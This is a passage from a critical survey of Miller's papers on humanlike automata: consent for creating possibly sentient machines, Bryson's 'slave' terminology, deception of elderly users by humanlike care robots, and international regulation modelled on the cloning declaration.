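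This is a much fuller form of the expanding-circle argument that Miller set out to refute. Seval finds the comparison with animals plausible but doubts that it is strong enough to support the argument. In Gordon's account, animals entered the circle because people can wrong them, whereas robots would earn citizenship because they can reason and act as moral agents. Miller objects to the same comparison because animals, like humans, have no maker. Gordon could answer Seval's doubt by showing that robots can be wronged too, but that would not satisfy Miller, who already assumes a sentient automaton.

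## Research consent, care robots and later reviews, 2017 to 2021

In a 2017 paper on research consent, Miller considers what the builders of an automaton would owe it if it could be sentient, since they would affect its interests before anyone else did. He begins with the rules that protect human subjects. The Nuremberg Code responded to the experiments of Nazi doctors, and the Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, set the standard that most medical researchers now follow. Its best-known requirement is informed consent: people must learn a study's purpose and risks and agree freely before they take part. Miller thinks that an ethics committee today would have to reject Victor Frankenstein's experiment.

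### A consent that nobody can give

Miller proposes a "Three-dimensional Turing Test" for automata meant to resemble people in body, emotion and social behaviour as well as conversation. Alan Turing's 1950 test covered only conversation. In Miller's version, assessors watch an automaton and a human being interact with each other, and perhaps with other people. If the assessors cannot tell which is which after a set period, say two hours, the automaton counts as maximally humanlike.

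Miller argues that if people cannot readily say why such a being is not human, they have no immediate reason to deny it human moral status. He recognizes that a machine might pass this test without experiencing anything, but his argument requires only that human-level status be plausible, because researchers would then risk experimenting on a being with a right to refuse. The test is less useful for ruling out moral status, since a sentient machine that did not look human would fail it. Miller treats the test as an extreme case and accepts that less humanlike machines may deserve protection too.

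The paradox is that researchers need a subject's consent before they begin, but this research creates the subject, so the automaton cannot answer until the work is done. Miller accepts that engineers may experiment on parts, since a mechanical hand has no right to refuse. He is concerned with the final assembly, when researchers join tested parts into a device that may turn out to have human status, and he thinks they should treat it in the meantime as if it had. In his view, guardians may consent for a child or a mentally disabled patient in a particular experiment, but they cannot consent for the automaton to research whose aim is to make it exist.

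Miller responds to the apparent counterexample that no fetus consents to being born by calling the comparison a category mistake, because gestation is not research. A scientific experiment isolates a variable, usually has a control group, tests a hypothesis that could prove false, and belongs to a research community that checks the results. Constructing a maximally humanlike automaton would have all of these features, while a pregnancy has none.

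He then considers two gradual methods. Engineers could build a series of machines, each a little more humanlike than the last, and ask each one for its consent. Or they could assemble a single machine in stages, first asking for consent when it is perhaps half complete and cannot answer, then asking again after adding each component. Both methods require a way to tell whether the machine understands what it is agreeing to. Researchers would have to learn how to tell from the previous stage, where they had the same difficulty. Programming the machine to say yes would be cheating. Miller adds that any answer comes too late, because a machine that refuses has already undergone the research that enabled it to refuse. This objection is weaker, since a refusal could still stop the next stage, much as a patient can withdraw from a clinical trial.

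Consent rules exist partly to protect people who refuse. A finished automaton might say that it would have refused consent, and no research team can guarantee that it wouldn't. Miller concludes that responsible review boards could not approve research aimed at a maximally humanlike automaton. He doesn't say how humanlike a machine must be before the prohibition applies. He asks ethics boards to start discussing the question because they would face doubtful cases well before a maximally humanlike one.

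### Whether the argument also forbids having children

A grown child might also say that she would have refused to be born. If a possible later refusal were enough to make creating someone wrong, parents would be doing wrong as well as engineers. Miller avoids this result only by claiming that reproduction is not research. In a note, he remarks that his argument would still hold, and might even gain support, if coming into existence required consent. But then nobody could permissibly have children, and his own dissertation had concluded that people in some cultures should.

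Research is also hard to separate from reproduction. Miller says that in-vitro fertilisation and embryo selection only trigger a development that is not itself an experiment. That claim is harder to make about a child whose genes a laboratory has edited to test a technique, because the scientists would watch the child's development to see whether the edit worked. Miller leaves gene therapy on eggs and sperm for separate work.

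Automata raise the opposite problem. Suppose a company has finished its research and now manufactures copies of a settled design. It tests no new hypothesis, so on Miller's account it would seem to need no consent. But the thousandth automaton would have no more say in its creation than the first, and if it was wrong not to ask the first for consent, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable not to ask the others.

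A better explanation may be that consent protects those who already exist from being used, and before the final assembly there is nobody to use. The case against building the automaton would then depend on the life it could expect, such as whether it would suffer or be owned. Consent would still matter once the automaton existed; for example, it could decline to take Miller's two-hour test.

Prohibition also has a practical weakness. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) notes that nobody can rule out systems of uncertain consciousness emerging as a side effect of other work. It therefore looks for graduated consent procedures that researchers could use without first establishing consciousness. Such procedures would avoid Miller's all-or-nothing verdict, but they would still have to distinguish real agreement from agreement a system was programmed to give.

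### Bryson and the word "slave"

Miller adds that an automaton with a fixed occupation would not be fully humanlike, because humans are not made to be nurses or soldiers. A company would have little reason to build a machine it could not put to use. Miller thinks engineers might build one anyway, for the challenge, the prestige or the spin-offs, or because they look forward to a future in which machines replace humanity.

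In the same discussion, Miller objects to Bryson's use of the word "slave" for robots. He argues that absolute control over one thing strengthens a will that disregards everything else. He adds that busy people can pay willing servants, and that a farmer can use animals without being merely their master. He therefore suggests that Bryson should have called robots tools.

Bryson had already explained in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that by slaves she meant "servants you own", not people you own, and that robots are tools. She had also dropped the slogan from her talks before Miller's paper appeared. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she wrote that she had taken it for granted that humans cannot be slaves, and so had expected the word to make clear that robots are not human. She had since realised that nobody can use it without invoking its human history.

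Bryson and Miller still disagree about ownership. Bryson thinks it good to have servants as long as nobody is dehumanised, while Miller thinks mastery can harm the owner even when the servant is a machine. Miller does not object to tools such as hammers, over which people have complete control, so the harm to an owner's character might come from giving orders to something that looks and answers like a person. Bryson also wants to avoid this. She says robots should not be humanlike if builders can help it, and their memories should be backed up, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a human being from a fire.

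### Deception in care

Designers have the best reason to ignore that advice when they build machines to care for the elderly. In *Human Rights of Users of Humanlike Care Automata*, Miller (2020) accepts that their motives are mostly benign. People live longer, relatives live far away, and few workers will do the job for what the elderly can pay. A machine with an expressive face might relieve loneliness better than one without, because human faces evoke emotional responses in the brain. Miller objects that designers make the machine more humanlike precisely to produce those responses.

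He imagines a care-home resident meeting a new carer that looks and acts human. If the staff say nothing, they deceive her by omission, and a news story or an accident could expose the deception. He therefore suggests screening residents for their willingness and telling those who pass what the carer is. But he thinks the deception continues even then. If the resident invites the carer to have tea and cakes, it can either say that it cannot drink, which may make her suspect deception, or pretend to eat and drink. Engineers might find a way to turn the cake into energy, but this would not be biological digestion. Similar problems arise with sleeping, sneezing and memories of growing up.

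The informed resident knows that her guest is a machine, so the cake need not fool her, and it is hard to say what false belief she has. Miller partly concedes this when he describes such a person as "duped voluntarily". His other charge, manipulation, fits better, because the machine's face may still affect her when she knows the truth. But such manipulation does not always wrong someone. Using a face to comfort a resident who has asked for company is different from using it to persuade her to change her will. The charge of deception is more convincing for a resident with dementia, who may forget what the staff told her.

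Miller responds to the objection that a deception nobody detects does no harm. He allows that minor deceptions, such as an overly puffed bag of crisps, may be tolerable in business, but says that care is more than a business transaction because it reflects how people value human life. Some people would compare the carer to a novel or film, whose illusions people accept willingly. Miller replies that few viewers mistake an actor for the real Abraham Lincoln, and that a film lasts two hours, while a resident may live with her carer for years.

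Miller also considers the "uncanny valley", Masahiro Mori's idea that machines that look almost human repel people. In his main text, Miller describes this as a disgust that fades with familiarity, but Mori's idea is about how closely a machine resembles a human, as Miller recognises in a note. His reply holds on either reading, because a deception is still a deception after people get used to it.

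### From deception to human rights

Miller draws on the philosopher Henry Shue to argue that deception violates human rights. Shue calls security and subsistence "basic rights" because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. He also holds that rights protect people too weak to protect themselves, and that rights are tied to dignity because they justify demands, not just requests. Miller applies this to the elderly. Age and illness limit their enjoyment of many rights, such as taking part in cultural life, and he argues that stronger people should compensate for this as far as they can. Unlike age and illness, murder, theft and fraud are caused by people, so he considers the duty to refrain from them absolute. Miller counts a machine designed to pass for something else as fraud, and therefore as an attack on dignity.

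The step from deception to fraud is weak. Fraud ordinarily involves misleading someone to gain at their expense, and a care home does not do that if it discloses what the carer is and obtains consent. Shue's account helps explain why deceiving a dependent person is especially serious, but it does not show that a humanlike design is deceptive.

Miller's deeper complaint is about the society that wants such machines. He argues that the low pay of care workers, compared with that of leading figures in sport, film or finance, shows how little wealthy countries value the very young and the very old. He contrasts this with small bands of hunter-gatherers, in which much of the group looked after the children and people respected the elderly. Some of his evidence is poor. As proof that people rank success above life, he reports that half the athletes in a study would take a drug that guaranteed victory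 but killed them in five years, but the paper he cites tested the general population, according to its title.

If the values are at fault, one could change them and leave the machines alone. Miller replies that the two are hard to separate, because a society that properly valued its vulnerable members would have no motive to build robot carers. But he also attributes the shortage to longer lives and scattered families, and even a society that honoured care might want help lifting patients at night. Bryson notes that robots can physically support the infirm without looking human. Such robots would avoid Miller's charge of deception, but his complaint that society has shunted the elderly aside would remain.

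### Regulation, and the cloning precedent

Miller wants international rules on humanlike machines but would start with researchers, who would discuss limits in their own laboratories. He doubts that a rule imposed from above would work at first, because machines can be humanlike to any degree, whereas a material is usually either fissile or not. Universities and companies would take up the question next, followed by professional associations, and colleagues could shun those who went too far. Proposals would then go to legislatures and national agencies, and finally to international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Miller expects resistance from companies that have already invested in the technology and from policymakers who share the values he criticises.

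One of his precedents is human cloning, which he wrongly says the United Nations banned in 2005. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on member states to prohibit human cloning and to pass national laws to do so, but it is not binding. It followed failed efforts to draw up a binding treaty, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

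The wording is also open to dispute. It calls on states to prohibit every form of cloning "inasmuch as" cloning conflicts with dignity and with protecting human life. A government could read "inasmuch as" as a condition and argue that cloning cells for medical research conflicts with neither. Miller also cites the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and national laws, which are better examples of actual prohibitions. The history of cloning therefore supports his advice to build agreement from below more than his hope for a single worldwide rule.

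### The review essay of 2021

A year later, Miller reviewed three books together in *Human Rights Review*. A German library catalogue lists the essay under the first of them, as *The Epistemology and Morality of Human Kinds by Marion Godman* (2021). Godman argues that groups such as genders, cultures and ethnicities are "historical kinds", which persist because each generation copies models from the one before. In his own version of the essay, titled *What You Are and Its Affects on Moral Status*, Miller connects this with a problem for anti-discrimination policy. To protect a group, officials must classify its members, sometimes with categories that hostile outsiders invented or that some members reject.

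In *Robot Rights*, David Gunkel separates whether robots could have rights from whether they should, and finds all four combinations of answers inadequate. One of his complaints is that people first decide what a robot is and then derive its rights from that, which violates David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Miller replies that Hume objected to moralists who take this step without justifying it, and may not have thought it impossible. He adds that practical ethics always relies on some account of what things are, such as that gorillas are sentient. This is a fair answer to a general ban on such reasoning, but Miller still needs to justify his own step from the fact that someone built an automaton to a conclusion about its rights.

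Gunkel bases his alternative on Emmanuel Levinas's view that ethics comes before any account of what a being is, so that we meet another being as an "Other" and respond to it before classifying it. Miller sympathises with the wish to escape human-centred standards, but suggests that some readers will find the idea obscure and doubts that it would settle practical cases.

Miller returns to the consent problem in his review of Susan Schneider's *Artificial You*. Schneider recommends that researchers avoid making machines whose moral status is unclear. Miller adds that the device has interests too, and that developing a sentient one without its informed consent may work against its status. He also asks whether a conscious machine that was content with dull or dangerous work would still be a slave, and compares the idea to plantation owners' illusions about happy slaves. Philosophers still disagree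 about creating such machines. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites Petersen's view that it is permissible to create AI systems trained to be willing servants, and notes that Schwitzgebel and Garza reject it.

### Whether the three automata papers conflict

In 2015, Miller argued that humans need not grant automata full human rights, because automata are constructed for a purpose. In 2017, he treated human-level moral status as plausible for the same kind of machine. These positions are compatible, since a being can have high moral status without having every human right. But in the 2017 consent paper, Miller also writes that a maximally humanlike automaton may turn out to merit "all the rights that human beings enjoy". He adds that observers who cannot tell it from a human have no immediate reason to treat it differently, although in 2015 he had given its construction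 as such a reason. He cites the 2015 article but does not explain the change.

The most charitable reading is that the 2017 argument is precautionary. Researchers might owe an automaton the benefit of the doubt even if Miller believes it lacks full rights. This reading removes the formal contradiction, but it implies that his 2015 argument leaves room for doubt. If that argument were conclusive, the automaton could not turn out to merit all human rights. Its builders might still need its consent, but Miller would have to base that duty on a narrower right.

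The 2020 paper on care robots is closer to Miller's 2015 paper than to his 2017 paper on consent. He repeats that machines have a purpose and humans do not, and allows in a note that automata might merit some rights, "though not the full panoply of human rights". He adds that abusing a sentient automaton would be immoral. He had implied something similar in 2015 by noting that buying or selling a sufficiently humanlike automaton would amount to slavery. An automaton built to be a carer is not fully humanlike by the 2017 standard, but he calls such carers maximally humanlike throughout the 2020 paper.

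All three papers support limits on building these machines, but for different reasons. In the 2015 paper, a population could refuse to build them for its own safety. In the 2017 paper, review boards would stop the research to protect the automaton, and in the 2020 paper, regulators would step in to protect the patient. The last two reasons would not always apply to the same machines. A convincing human replica with no inner life could deceive a patient but could not give or withhold consent. Nobody would mistake a conscious machine in a plain metal case for a human, but its builders would still have made it without its consent.
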